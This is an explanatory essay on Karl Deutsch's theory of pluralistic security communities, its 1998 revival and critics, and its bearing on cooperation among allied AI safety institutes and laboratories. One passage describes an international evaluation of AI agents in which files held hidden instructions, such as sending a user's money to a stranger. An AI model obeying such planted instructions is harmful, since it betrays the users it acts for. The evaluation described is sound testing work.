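# Karl Deutsch's pluralistic security community as a goal for international order in the age of AI

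## Deutsch's 1957 study of how states stop expecting war

A pluralistic security community is a group of sovereign states whose people dependably expect their governments to settle disputes with one another without war. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues developed the idea in 1957 from the history of Europe and North America. The idea now bears on whether the allied states and laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, could stop fearing one another.

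### Anarchy, alliances and the absence of fear

In international relations, "anarchy" means that no government stands above states. A state under attack has no police to call, so it arms itself in advance. Its neighbor cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defense, so it arms too. Both end up with more weapons and less safety, although neither may have wanted a fight. Uncertainty about intentions is enough to start this cycle, which is called the security dilemma. Realists explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power. *Security Communities* (Adler and Barnett, 1998) summarizes their view as holding that states always expect war, though it does not happen all the time, and that alliances or deterrence can only postpone it.

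Several different relationships can keep two states out of war. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war for four decades while each prepared in detail to destroy the other. Greece and Turkey both joined the NATO alliance in 1952 but came close to fighting over Cyprus in 1974. An alliance is an agreement to help one another against outsiders, and it does not necessarily remove fear among the allies. Norway and Sweden had no alliance for most of the twentieth century (Norway joined NATO in 1949, Sweden only in 2024), yet neither worried about an attack by the other.

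Deutsch wanted to explain relationships like the Scandinavian one. Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends*, places them on a scale that runs from anarchy to balance of power, rapprochement, security community, federal union and, finally, unitary state. A security community is therefore a much closer relationship than a truce between rivals, but it stops short of a common government.

### Ten histories of union and break-up

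Richard Van Wagenen, later one of Deutsch's co-authors, proposed the term "security community" in the early 1950s. The theory came from a research group at Princeton whose members had each written a case study of a political union that formed or fell apart. According to Merritt, Russett and Dahl (2001), in *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, the studies were little more than a collection until the group invited Deutsch to join in 1953 and pull them together. Deutsch had led anti-Nazi groups as a student in Prague and had stayed in the United States after the Munich agreement of 1938 made it unsafe to go home. His doctoral dissertation treated a nation as a people bound together by habits and channels of communication. At Princeton he asked whether these could also bind nations to each other.

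*Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957) examined whether the countries around the North Atlantic could become a community in which war among members is highly improbable. Deutsch's team called a group of people "integrated" once it had a sense of community, together with institutions and practices strong enough to assure dependable expectations of peaceful change for a long time. "Peaceful change" meant resolving common problems without large-scale physical force, normally through settled procedures. Integration was distinct from "amalgamation", the merger of formerly independent units under some type of common government.

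Because the two things can vary separately, the team could sort political relationships into four cells.

| | Integrated: people dependably expect peaceful change | Not integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **One government** | Amalgamated security community: the United States in 1957 | The Habsburg Empire in 1914 |
| **Separate governments** | Pluralistic security community: Norway and Sweden in 1957 | The United States and the Soviet Union in 1957 |

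The Habsburg case is a problem for the view that a common government ends war. The Habsburgs had ruled their peoples for centuries and still could not count on their peaceful consent. Deutsch's definition refers to people rather than states, so a civil war breaks a security community as surely as an invasion does. *Domestic Instability and Security Communities* argues that the test of dependable peaceful change should apply within states as much as between them, and finds support in Deutsch's own work.

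The team compared ten histories, all from the North Atlantic area and all with a known outcome. Some were lasting unions: the making of England in the Middle Ages, England's later unions with Wales and Scotland, the unifications of Germany and Italy, and Switzerland's slow growth into a federation. Others broke up: Ireland left the United Kingdom, the Habsburg Empire dissolved, and Norway ended its union with Sweden. The United States belonged in both groups because it united, split in the Civil War and reunited.

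Norway and Sweden were especially instructive because they became a security community after their uneasy union under one king broke up. Berg (2009) notes in *The Nineteenth Century Norwegian-Swedish Border* that Deutsch dated their shared belief in peaceful change to the years after the union ended peacefully in 1905.

The team compared these histories and listed the conditions that the successes shared and the failures lacked or lost. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but it tests them poorly. The team ended with twelve candidate conditions and ten histories, several of which contained more than one episode, and a comparison this small cannot show which conditions were responsible for the successes.

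### A short list of conditions and a long one

Amalgamation turned out to be demanding. The team judged nine conditions essential to it:

- compatible main values
- a distinctive way of life
- an expectation of economic gain
- a marked rise in the political and administrative capabilities of at least some members
- superior economic growth in at least some members
- unbroken links of communication across territories and social classes
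- a political elite that was broadening to admit newcomers
- mobility of persons
- many different kinds of exchange

Three more conditions seemed likely to matter. Benefits had to flow in both directions over time, groups had to trade roles now and then (so that the same people were not always in the minority, for example), and each side had to be able to predict the other's behavior.

Only two or three of the twelve conditions seemed very important for a pluralistic community. The members' major political values had to be compatible. In the North Atlantic these included democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law, while differences over religion or the welfare state could remain. Governments also had to be able to respond to one another's needs and messages quickly, adequately and without violence, which is what Deutsch meant by mutual responsiveness. The possible third condition was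 mutual predictability of behavior, which the team thought was closely tied to responsiveness.

Deutsch's theory of communication connects these conditions. People who trade, travel and correspond learn how the other side behaves, and they come to trust it as their predictions prove correct. A government that trusts its neighbor can risk listening to the neighbor's complaints and acting on them, which gives the neighbor a reason to do the same. Adler and Barnett quote a passage from the 1957 book that describes a sense of community as a continuing process of attention, communication, "perception of needs, and responsiveness". On this account, conduct has to sustain the shared feeling, and a government that stops responding to its neighbors could presumably weaken it.

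Merritt and colleagues, two of whom had worked with Deutsch at Yale, write that in Deutsch's view large-scale community rested less on high levels of mutual responsiveness than on two-way channels of communication between elites and masses and among ordinary people. The book's own short list of conditions, however, puts responsiveness near the top. The two readings are compatible if responsiveness depends on those channels, but the emphasis on responsiveness suggests looking for trouble in how governments treat each other's requests, while the emphasis on channels suggests checking whether their societies are in touch at all.

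An independent study by the political scientist Michael Haas in 1986 only partly supported Deutsch's list of twelve variables. Haas compared successful and unsuccessful organizations in Asia and the Pacific that had aimed at something like a security community. Compatibility of main values was the principal variable with a statistically significant relationship to success.

The team began with the history of unions and ended up recommending something less than union. Pluralistic communities, in a phrase quoted in an essay at E-International Relations, were "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve". This is partly because they require fewer conditions and partly because union places heavy demands on a common government. Merritt and colleagues explain that once units merge, the exchanges between them multiply, and so do the demands on the common government. If it cannot build up its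 capabilities as fast, the members become frustrated and then hostile. Union among unequal partners can also entrench the exploitation of the weak by the strong and lend it legitimacy. Deutsch concluded that common government was neither necessary nor sufficient for peace, and that a premature attempt at it could cause the war it was supposed to prevent.

The historical record seemed to favor pluralistic communities over amalgamated ones. Amalgamated communities had failed in the American Civil War and in Ireland. Deutsch's team found only one pluralistic case that ended in war. Austria and Prussia both belonged to the German Confederation from 1815 and fought each other in 1866, and the team doubted that even they had ever formed a security community. That doubt is reasonable, but it exposes a problem with the comparison. A merged state has a constitution and a founding date, so its failure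 is easy to see. Because a pluralistic community exists only in expectations, the natural conclusion when war comes is that the expectations were never dependable. Pluralism's good record may be partly due to failed communities being counted as cases where no community existed.

Two further findings went against common opinion at the time. The team classed foreign military threats as helpful but not essential to integration, whereas many people assumed that a shared enemy brings states together for good. Such threats mostly produced temporary alliances, while lasting unions drew their main support from elsewhere. The team also found that integration usually grew around a "core of strength", a unit larger and more advanced than its neighbors in administration, economy and education, as Prussia was in Germany and England in Britain. Many had assumed instead that a community of states needs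 a balance of power among its members, so that none can dominate. Strength alone was not enough, because neighbors had good reason to keep their distance from a strong state that would not listen to them. The core also had to be responsive, and the team thought responsiveness mattered more in the end.

Deutsch's team found that the North Atlantic area as a whole was far from integrated, though it had moved a long way in that direction. Some pairs of countries within it, such as the United States and Canada, had already become pluralistic security communities. The team did not recommend a federal union. It wanted the existing governments to become more responsive to one another, and NATO to develop its economic and social side so that it would be more than a military alliance. In 2026, the Greenland dispute would test the trust between NATO's members.

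### Counting letters and trade

A sense of community is hard to observe, and statesmen claim it whether or not it exists. Deutsch therefore looked for traces of it in transaction flows such as trade, mail, migration, travel and study abroad. As Adler and Barnett describe the method, the crucial sign was that exchanges between societies grew faster than exchanges within them.

Raw transaction totals are misleading because large countries exchange a great deal with everybody. In *A Statistical Model of the Gross Analysis of Transaction Flows*, Savage and Deutsch (1960) therefore calculated what the flows would be if every country were indifferent to its choice of partner. Departures from that baseline may indicate preference. Savage and Deutsch illustrated the method with imports and exports in the North Atlantic area in 1928. They designed it for three to more than a hundred actors, with an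 early IBM computer to do the arithmetic.

The index that goes with the model is the actual flow minus the expected flow, divided by the expected flow. Suppose that a group of countries exchanges 1,000 letters in a year. Country A sends 200 of them, or 20 percent, and country B receives 100, or 10 percent. If nobody cared who wrote to whom, B would receive 10 percent of A's letters:

expected letters from A to B = 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 20

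If 30 letters go from A to B, the index is (30 − 20) / 20 = 0.5, meaning A sends 50% more than the 20 letters that indifference would produce. A value of zero means no sign of preference, and −1 means A sends B nothing.

The full model also corrects for the fact that a country sends no foreign mail to itself, and the correction can be large. If A also receives 200 of the 1,000 letters, then all the letters it sends must go to the countries that receive the other 800. B receives 100 of those 800, so a first rough adjustment raises the expected number from 20 to 25 and lowers the index from 0.5 to 0.2. The full model makes this adjustment for every country at once. Other statisticians later found that the 1960 procedure needed some correction, and extended it to cases where trade between certain countries is restricted.

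Because the index removes the effect of size, two societies can become far more involved in each other's lives without changing it, as long as their dealings with everyone else grow at the same pace. If every flow in the example doubles, the expected number rises to 40 and the actual number to 60, but the index is still 0.5.

Deutsch later tested the approach in *Integration and Arms Control in the European Political Environment* (1966). He wanted to learn which arms control measures Europeans would accept over the following decade, so he needed to know where Europe was heading. From trade and other transactions, the elite press, opinion surveys, and interviews with French and West German leaders, he concluded that European integration had slowed since the mid-1950s and had "stopped or reached a plateau since 1957–58". The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union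 and the most ambitious institution of European integration, had begun work at about the same time, in 1958.

Inglehart (1967), in *An End to European Integration?*, examined much of the same data and reached nearly the opposite view: in some respects integration might have moved into full gear only since 1958. He had collected questionnaires from about 5,000 young people in the Netherlands, France, West Germany and England, who were more favorable to European unification than their elders. Before the Community existed, British adults had favored unification more than French adults did. Among the young, the French favored it more, after growing up inside the Community while Britain stayed out. If people form such attitudes early and keep them, the effects of the Community, founded in 1958, would take years to show in the behavior of adults. Inglehart called the surveys only a spot check,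 since he had no money for a probability sample and had to weight the answers to make up for a shortage of working-class students.

He also criticized Deutsch's trade index because foreign trade tends to shrink in proportion to national output as countries industrialize. A falling figure might therefore reflect economic maturity rather than a loss of affection or trust. The United States, for example, had grown more involved in world affairs while trade remained a small part of its economy. This objection applies to any comparison of foreign with domestic exchange. It applies less to the index in the letters example, which contains no domestic flows, though that index does not register overall growth, as already described.

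The larger difficulty is that Deutsch and Inglehart were mostly arguing about support for European unification, whereas the 1957 definition concerns whether people expect war. A plateau in trade preferences did not mean that the French and the Germans had begun to fear each other again. Adler and Barnett, who rebuilt the theory in 1998, object that Deutsch's counts left out the social relations that accompany transactions. For example, thirty letters ordering machine parts and thirty letters of diplomatic protest produce the same index value of 0.5. Researchers can use the index to find pairs of countries worth a closer look, which is much of what Savage and Deutsch said it was for. To learn whether those countries have stopped expecting war, they need other evidence, such as what citizens tell interviewers, where armies are stationed and which enemies general staffs plan against.

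## The revival of 1998 and its critics

For about three decades after 1957, scholars praised Deutsch's idea but seldom used it. A community of states sounded romantic while two blocs prepared for nuclear war. Researchers studying cooperation turned to economic interdependence and international regimes, the sets of rules that states accept on a particular issue. Their theories generally took what states want as given, so they could not explain how a government stops wanting protection from a neighbor.

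The end of the Cold War drew new attention to security communities. Governments in the former Eastern bloc asked to join Western Europe's institutions without waiting for an invitation, and defense officials began to talk about shared values as a source of security. In *Governing Anarchy*, Adler and Barnett (1996) proposed a new research program on security communities. Their 1998 book followed with case studies from well beyond the North Atlantic.

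Adler and Barnett rebuilt the theory on constructivism, the view that shared ideas and interaction, not just material power, form states' identities and interests. Constructivists accept that tanks and money are real, but argue that a tank's effect depends on what people believe about its owner. Neoliberal institutionalists, who hold a rival theory, also expect cooperation, but they think states set up institutions to get more of what they already want. Constructivists add that years of dealing with one another can change what states want.

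### How the model works

Adler and Barnett keep the core of Deutsch's definition but apply it to regions that do not have to be geographically continuous, so they count Australia as a member of the Western community. Members of a security community share values and an identity, deal with each other directly in many areas of life, and do favors without demanding an immediate return. They can still compete hard over trade or influence, as long as none of them considers using force. Adler and Barnett drop Deutsch's assumption that any political community would settle its disputes peacefully, and point out that some groups could be "war communities", whose members share a way of life that includes fighting each other.

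The process begins when states look toward one another because of a new technology, an outside threat, a change in migration or the environment, or a new idea about what is possible. These very different beginnings can lead to the same result. At first, the governments only want to coordinate and need not trust each other.

What happens next depends partly on power and knowledge, which the model treats as structure. A strong state can push others to cooperate, occasionally by coercion, and take on the burden of getting cooperation started. It can also attract weaker states that expect to become safer and richer by joining, and its standing helps it define what membership means. Knowledge here means shared understandings of which conduct is legitimate. Liberal democracy is the usual candidate for their source. It may give people in different countries similar ideas about tolerance and the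 rule of law, and it may encourage strong civil societies whose members deal with each other across borders. Adler and Barnett treat both explanations as hypotheses, and think that a shared commitment to economic development might have the same effect.

Within this structure, transactions, organizations and social learning can change the states themselves. Organizations check whether members keep their promises, which makes it safer to cooperate before trust exists. They also bring together officials, who find out how colleagues from other countries see a problem and sometimes come to see it the same way. Social learning is a change in what people consider real, possible and desirable. A government that buys better radar because its neighbor is arming has only adapted, while one that concludes the neighbor was never a danger has learned in this sense. Adler and Barnett also criticize Deutsch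 for paying too little attention to political leaders, since contact between peoples creates only a tendency toward community until somebody builds institutions on it.

The last step is mutual trust and a shared identity, which together produce dependable expectations of peaceful change. Trust, on their definition, is believing despite uncertainty. Trust comes first because people need at least some of it before they can think of themselves as one group, and the shared identity then deepens it.

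Almost any history of improving relations will fit Adler and Barnett's model, because every factor in its middle tier can strengthen every other. They offer the model as a guide to research and say they are not proposing a general theory of how security communities develop.

### Trust, threats and enforcement

Adler and Barnett's main example of what trust does is France, which left NATO's integrated military command in the mid-1960s and insisted on keeping its own nuclear force. French weapons could have destroyed neighboring cities, yet the allies did not regard them as a threat to their survival. The same countries worried a great deal when they suspected Iraq and Iran of merely trying to develop nuclear weapons. If the allies had judged threats by capability, they should have feared France more. Adler and Barnett conclude that the allies judged France by what they had come to believe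 about it over years of experience.

American officials in the 1960s objected to independent European nuclear forces, including France's, because they feared losing control of a crisis with the Soviet Union. They doubted French judgment, but nobody was preparing for a French attack. A realist could reply that France and its neighbors needed each other against the Soviet Union. That need disappeared in 1991, and Germany still did not arm itself against French warheads. This later restraint is probably better evidence for the theory than the episode in the book.

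Trust also affects how a community keeps order. Deutsch expected political communities to hold together partly through enforcement from above. Adler and Barnett disagree, arguing that a community that depends heavily on enforcement is probably not a security community. They base this on a distinction between regulative and constitutive norms. A regulative norm, such as a fishing quota, restrains a state that might gain by breaking it, so somebody has to watch for cheating and punish it. A constitutive norm is part of how a state understands itself. Sweden does not calculate every year whether it would gain by invading Norway and then decide that the penalties are too high. If it did, Norway would have good reason to prepare for a year when the calculation came out differently, and its expectation of peace would no longer be dependable.

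The claim allows for rules and inspections. States that do not yet trust each other need outside bodies to verify what they do, and Adler and Barnett expect those bodies to shrink or matter less as trust grows. They even accept that a very close community may use force against a member that breaks its core norms, so the meaning of the claim depends a lot on how "heavily" is read. The claim is also hard to test, because an observer who sees both inspectors and peace cannot tell whether the peace would survive without the inspectors.

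### Phases and indicators

Adler and Barnett divide the development of a security community into three phases and split the last one in two. They do not claim that every community has to follow this path.

| Phase | What the members are doing | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Coordinating for safety or trade, without aiming at a community | Exploratory diplomacy; outside bodies that verify promises; often a strong state that leads |
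| Ascendant | Building denser ties and losing their fear of each other | Shared intelligence; arms purchases that rely on partners' forces; less monitoring |
| Mature, loosely coupled | Restraining themselves, and expecting the others to do the same | Decisions by consensus; unfortified borders; war plans that leave fellow members out; a common idea of who is a threat; public language that appeals to the community |
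| Mature, tightly coupled | Aiding each other and sharing some authority | Combined forces; free movement of people; joint action against internal threats; shared law and enforcement |

Of the two mature forms, the loosely coupled community needs no alliance and few common institutions. The tightly coupled community has a system of rule somewhere between a sovereign state and a central regional government, and its people begin to act as citizens of the community as well as of their own countries.

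Some of these signs are ambiguous. In the nascent phase, a security organization can look exactly like an ordinary alliance. The model also sets no minimum number of years of peace. Adler and Barnett accept Deutsch's view that integration is a matter of fact rather than time, but they also look for deeply entrenched habits of settling conflicts peacefully.

### Does a shared identity have to come first?

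In the model, trust and a shared identity lead to the mature phase, and an undefended border is one sign of that phase. Sean Shore studied the United States and Canada from 1871 to 1940 for the same volume and found nearly the reverse order.

Until 1871, the United States and Britain had built forts and canals along the Canadian border and had come close to war several times, including over Maine, over Oregon and during the American Civil War. They stopped defending the border out of thrift and self-interest. Britain, worried about Germany, handed the day-to-day defense of Canada to the new Canadian government. That government preferred to rely on the Royal Navy and cut its military spending by two-thirds between 1871 and 1876. Many Americans wanted to annex Canada but expected it to join voluntarily, so they saw little use for an army in the north. The United States had stopped spending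 on its border forts by the mid-1870s, and some old forts became dance halls.

Trust grew out of this neglect. In 1880 the Canadian prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told a secret conference on imperial defense that war with the United States was "in the highest degree improbable". During the first three years of the First World War, Canada sent nearly half a million troops and nearly all its heavy artillery to Europe, leaving itself defenseless against the United States, which was still neutral. Politicians and historians on both sides began only in the 1910s and 1920s to celebrate North America as a place that, unlike Europe, had its own peaceful way of settling disputes. By 1935 this idea was strong enough that an American general caused a scandal by secretly asking Congress for an air base near the border, disguised as a stop for transcontinental flights. When the testimony came out,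 President Franklin Roosevelt rebuked the officers involved, and many Canadians laughed.

Both armies kept plans for war with each other throughout. From 1905 to 1940, the US Army War College practiced Plan Red, a plan for war with Britain and Canada, largely because no other hypothetical enemy made the exercise as demanding. A war plan is therefore weak evidence of fear unless someone in government takes it seriously.

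Shore doubts that other countries could repeat this history exactly, since Canada was not fully sovereign and had British protection. But the history does show that states can disarm for selfish reasons and come to trust each other afterwards. The undefended border was a cause of the community as well as a sign of it.

Force seems to have stopped playing a part in relations between the United States and Mexico in the 1940s, and Deutsch's team had counted the pair as a security community. Guadalupe Gonzalez and Stephan Haggard agree that the two countries became a loosely coupled community then, but describe trust between them as low. More contact often made relations worse. American settlers in Texas helped bring on the war of the 1840s, and Mexico lost nearly half its territory through that war and a later land sale. In the late twentieth century the two countries quarreled over migration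 and drugs. The North American Free Trade Agreement excluded migration, and from 1986 the United States put growing numbers of police on the border, with military support. Gonzalez and Haggard find that cooperation depended mainly on whether Mexico adopted policies that suited American interests.

This makes it hard to identify a security community by the absence of war, because by that measure the two borders look the same after the 1940s. The extra forces on the Mexican border do not settle the question either. They were there to stop migrants and smugglers, and Adler and Barnett allow a community to guard its borders against threats other than invasion.

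Unlike Mexico and the United States, the six Gulf monarchies that formed the Gulf Cooperation Council in 1981 had similar governments and cultures. Barnett and F. Gregory Gause found that a common "Gulf" identity was spreading among their citizens, especially after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but their rulers were growing further apart. A border clash between Saudi Arabia and Qatar killed three people in 1992, and in 1996 Qatari officials hinted that neighboring governments had helped with a coup plot. When Gause took part in a seminar at Qatar University in 1994, a local academic's first question was what the United States would do if one member of the council attacked another.

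The similarity of the Gulf societies was part of the trouble, because each ruler feared that a neighbor could easily work with his opponents at home. The smaller states also saw Saudi Arabia more as a would-be master than as a leader, and Western security guarantees gave them less reason to rely on each other. The suspicion lasted, and in 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain cut their transport links with Qatar for more than three years.

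Southeast Asia is a more hopeful case, and a test of whether a security community has to be liberal. Five governments founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967, soon after Indonesia ended an armed campaign against Malaysia. Most were not liberal democracies, and they traded little with each other. At first they shared a fear of communist insurgents at home. Amitav Acharya describes how they deliberately built an identity around quiet consultation and consensus. They created a council of ministers to settle disputes but never convened it, because a formal meeting would have meant admitting to a dispute.

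By the late 1990s no ASEAN member had fought another since joining. Acharya nevertheless calls ASEAN a nascent security community rather than a mature one, because the members' armed forces still planned for conflicts with each other and some of their arms purchases looked competitive. He also warns that new members would bring their own disputes. Cambodia joined in 1999 and fought Thailand across their border in 2011 and 2025. The fighting justified Acharya's caution, although it did not end the original members' long peace with one another.

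### Objections and replies

The realist political scientist Stephen Walt had already objected to this line of thought in a 1994 commentary that Adler and Barnett quote. He observed that family quarrels are often especially bitter and called shared identity "a weak reed on which to rest a forecast", since loyalties can change quickly. The Gulf case supports him. The best reply is that the theory also rests on the habits and interests people develop over decades of undefended borders and routine cooperation, which are hard to abandon even when a quarrel makes them feel less like a family. That explains why a community might last, but gives no way to predict when one will fail.

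Laurie Nathan wants Deutsch's test to apply inside states too, and *Domestic Instability and Security Communities* treats domestic peace as a necessary condition for a security community. Large-scale violence within a country makes its inhabitants insecure whatever their neighbors do, can spill across borders, and creates uncertainty that inhibits trust between governments. Adler and Barnett say that members must govern themselves in ways consistent with the community, but they never make domestic peace a minimum requirement. It is hard to decide how much violence should disqualify a country. More than 3,000 people died in the conflict in Northern Ireland between the late 1960s and 1998, yet Britain's relations with France and Norway remained as peaceful as before. Nathan is right that people in a country at war with itself cannot count on peace, but it is less clear that their neighbors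 must always begin to expect war.

Janice Bially Mattern questioned whether order among friendly states is as free of coercion as it looks. Her *Ordering International Politics* (2005) examines the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt and the United States forced them to stop, partly by withholding support for the British pound. She argues that the shared Anglo-American identity broke down in the crisis, so it could not have kept order. In her account, the two governments restored that identity through "representational force", language that coerces listeners by threatening a self-image they cannot bear to lose. For example, a British government that saw itself as a defender of the free world could not easily dismiss a comparison with the Soviet Union, which was crushing the Hungarian uprising at the same time.

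Adler and Barnett can answer that their model always included power, and that neither government expected the other to attack. The second point is strong. But such threats are a form of enforcement, and if friends use them to keep each other in line, it is harder to defend the claim that a real community needs little enforcement. Perhaps the claim holds for the ban on war but fails for nearly everything else that allies want from each other.

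Vincent Pouliot's *The Logic of Practicality* (2008) shifted attention from the identities states declare to what their officials do without thinking. In his account, peace exists when diplomacy is the self-evident way to handle a dispute and officials consider no other. Adler's work on NATO's expansion, published the same year, similarly described security communities as spreading through communities of practice, groups of people such as officers or diplomats who share a way of doing their job. Shore's history fits this view, since Americans and Canadians lived with an undefended border for decades before they made it part of their identity. Yet the 1935 scandal suggests that declared identity matters too, because it gave Roosevelt a principle to appeal to when his own officers departed from the habit.

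Adler and Patricia Greve later gave up the idea that a region must have one kind of order. They argue in *When security community meets balance of power* (2009) that the two systems often coexist or overlap, each with its own mixture of practices. ASEAN in the 1990s, with its consultations and contingency plans, looks like such an overlap. This view is more realistic than assigning each region a single kind of order, but it blurs the fairly sharp test in Deutsch's definition. A government that is still balancing against its neighbor does not dependably expect peace from that neighbor, so the pair fails the test. The idea of overlap works best for a region as a whole, where some pairs of states may pass while others fail.

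The 1998 model is least developed on how communities disintegrate. Adler and Barnett give the subject about a page. They suggest that the processes that build a community can also destroy it, and that the loss of mutual trust matters most. War among the members would be compelling evidence that the community has ended, but it would come too late to be useful. Simon Koschut's *Normative Change and Security Community Disintegration* (2016) traces the collapse to decay in the norms that hold the members together. An obvious difficulty is that allies often dispute norms. The United States disagreed sharply with France and Germany over the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and none of them began to prepare for war with the others. A theory of decay has to distinguish the disputes that destroy trust from the many that do not.

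In his chapter on Western Europe, Ole Wæver argues that the region became peaceful as governments gradually stopped treating their relations as a matter of security and argued about other things instead. By the 1990s, however, politicians had begun to defend European integration as the guarantee against a return to war. Once people believe that, an ordinary setback to integration starts to look like a danger to peace, and governments may begin to watch each other with suspicion again.

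## Cooperation on AI among allied states and laboratories since 2023

Nobody appears to have applied Deutsch's concept to AI by name. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants the US "national security community" to guard a computing center shared with US allies, but the phrase there means US intelligence and defense agencies. Proposals for allied work on AI borrow mainly from nuclear history and intelligence alliances. Testing them against Deutsch's conditions is an interpretation their authors have not endorsed, but it is useful because the proposals would require sovereign states to depend on each other for a technology that each might fear in the others' hands.

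### From Bletchley to a network of institutes

In November 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that people might misuse advanced AI and that AI systems might not act as their makers intended. Because China signed it, the declaration is only limited evidence of a security community. Rivals can agree that a danger exists and still fear each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear war.

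Britain and the United States also reached bilateral agreements on safety standards at the time. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) singled these out as important, although China's presence got most of the press attention. Each country then set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. By the end of 2024, the two institutes were working together on models from three leading companies before release, as Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*.

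Other governments founded their own institutes, and the US commerce secretary launched an international network of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not join, and in February 2025 it launched what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls its self-described counterpart to the institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised in its founding mission statement to share relevant research "as appropriate", which leaves each member free to decide what to withhold.

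The word "safety" has since disappeared from several of these names. Britain's body became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the network kept its ten members but changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator.

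The network has published three joint tests, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. For the part Singapore led, the institutes assembled 158 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks explicitly asked the agent to do harm. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Others were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their conduct, and human annotators made their own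 assessments. The institutes wanted to learn how to test agents more than to score these particular models.

This kind of work resembles the social learning in the 1998 model, since officials from different countries had to agree on what counts as safe behavior. But the partners had unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every institute in all three tests and found that the institutes that led a test also ran the models. Kenya went from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing ten fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member to represent Telugu and Hindi speakers. There is no record of Canada running models either, so money alone does not explain the division of labor.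 The documents do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role.

The United States did not take part in the third test, although it attended a meeting of the network's directors in Vancouver that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). Adan and colleagues found no later joint test. The members have turned to written guidance instead. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first best-practice document around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document, which NAAIMES (2026) addressed to independent evaluators, builds on guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The United States, the strongest member, has therefore kept much of its influence over methods while choosing which joint work to join.

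### What the institutes should share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that Britain and the United States would gain by sharing more with the network. Both host leading AI companies and learn about new models sooner than other governments. As the models become more dangerous, other countries may hold these two responsible for preventing a disaster. Sharing information would signal that they take that responsibility seriously, and the credibility they earned would make the other members more willing to cooperate. Thurnherr calls this a "confidence building measure", a term from arms control for steps such as announcing military exercises in advance. Trust built in a practical forum could also support closer collaboration if it became necessary.

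The proposal sorts information by whether it is sensitive or proprietary and by whether a leak could help others build stronger models or endanger national security.

- The institutes should share low-risk material by default. It includes evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident, testing software and lessons about running an institute.
- They should decide case by case on detailed testing methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and test results for models already on the market.
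- They should normally keep four kinds of material from the network: detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results for models not yet released, access to those models, and proprietary information such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government might still share some of this with a chosen ally.

Companies are part of the reason for this caution. If an institute cannot compel them to cooperate, they may stop doing so if it shares their secrets.

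Governments give up little by sharing the safest information, so sharing it reveals little about their intentions. Early access to an unreleased model would be much better evidence of trust, but Thurnherr would withhold it from the network. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses work by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which suggests that sharing complex safety technology requires a high degree of trust beforehand, because each side risks exposing secrets. Cooperation can both build trust and depend on it if governments begin with steps that risk little and go further as these succeed, much as the United States and Canada stopped spending on border forts before they came to trust each other. So far the network as a whole has mostly shared methods. Even the Canadian institute, which argues for openness in ISED's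 *What information should AI evaluators share?*, makes an exception for data on weapons and cyberattacks.

### Two plans for allied development

Zelikow and colleagues propose a coalition to find out what hostile governments or terrorists could do with the most advanced AI, and to prepare defenses. The coalition would also address the danger of losing control of a highly capable model. Its scientists would sometimes build models designed to do terrible harm, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens.

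Because this work is so sensitive, only a small circle would have access to it, starting with the British and American institutes and expanding from there. Zelikow and colleagues do not want it to extend automatically to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They leave open which other allies to invite. A wider group of countries that supply chips and other parts of the AI industry could cooperate on less sensitive matters, and China could join that group.

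The plan is vague about who would settle disagreements inside the small circle. Each government would keep its own power to regulate, and private companies would do most of the technical work. Zelikow and colleagues also point out that US law lets the president claim chips and other hardware for defense, even exclusively. An ally that relied on the coalition might reasonably want a promise about how Washington would use that power. They think the work will probably need the highest level on the research organization RAND's security scale, SL5, which "does not seem feasible without significant government assistance".

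Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, goes further and proposes that the allies build frontier models together. The United States would lead a partnership of governments and companies that might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and the Netherlands. Members would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They would start with a pilot project and add money if it succeeded.

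The US government would make the decisions, after notifying or consulting the others. Belfield thinks voting is unlikely, because it could cause gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. The US government would also have the greatest access to the models. Other members could use them over a network, or licensed bodies in their countries could receive the weights under strict security. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard. Protecting against a determined foreign state would require security level 4 or 5 (SL4 or SL5), with intrusive staff vetting and, in many cases, windowless, phone-free rooms.

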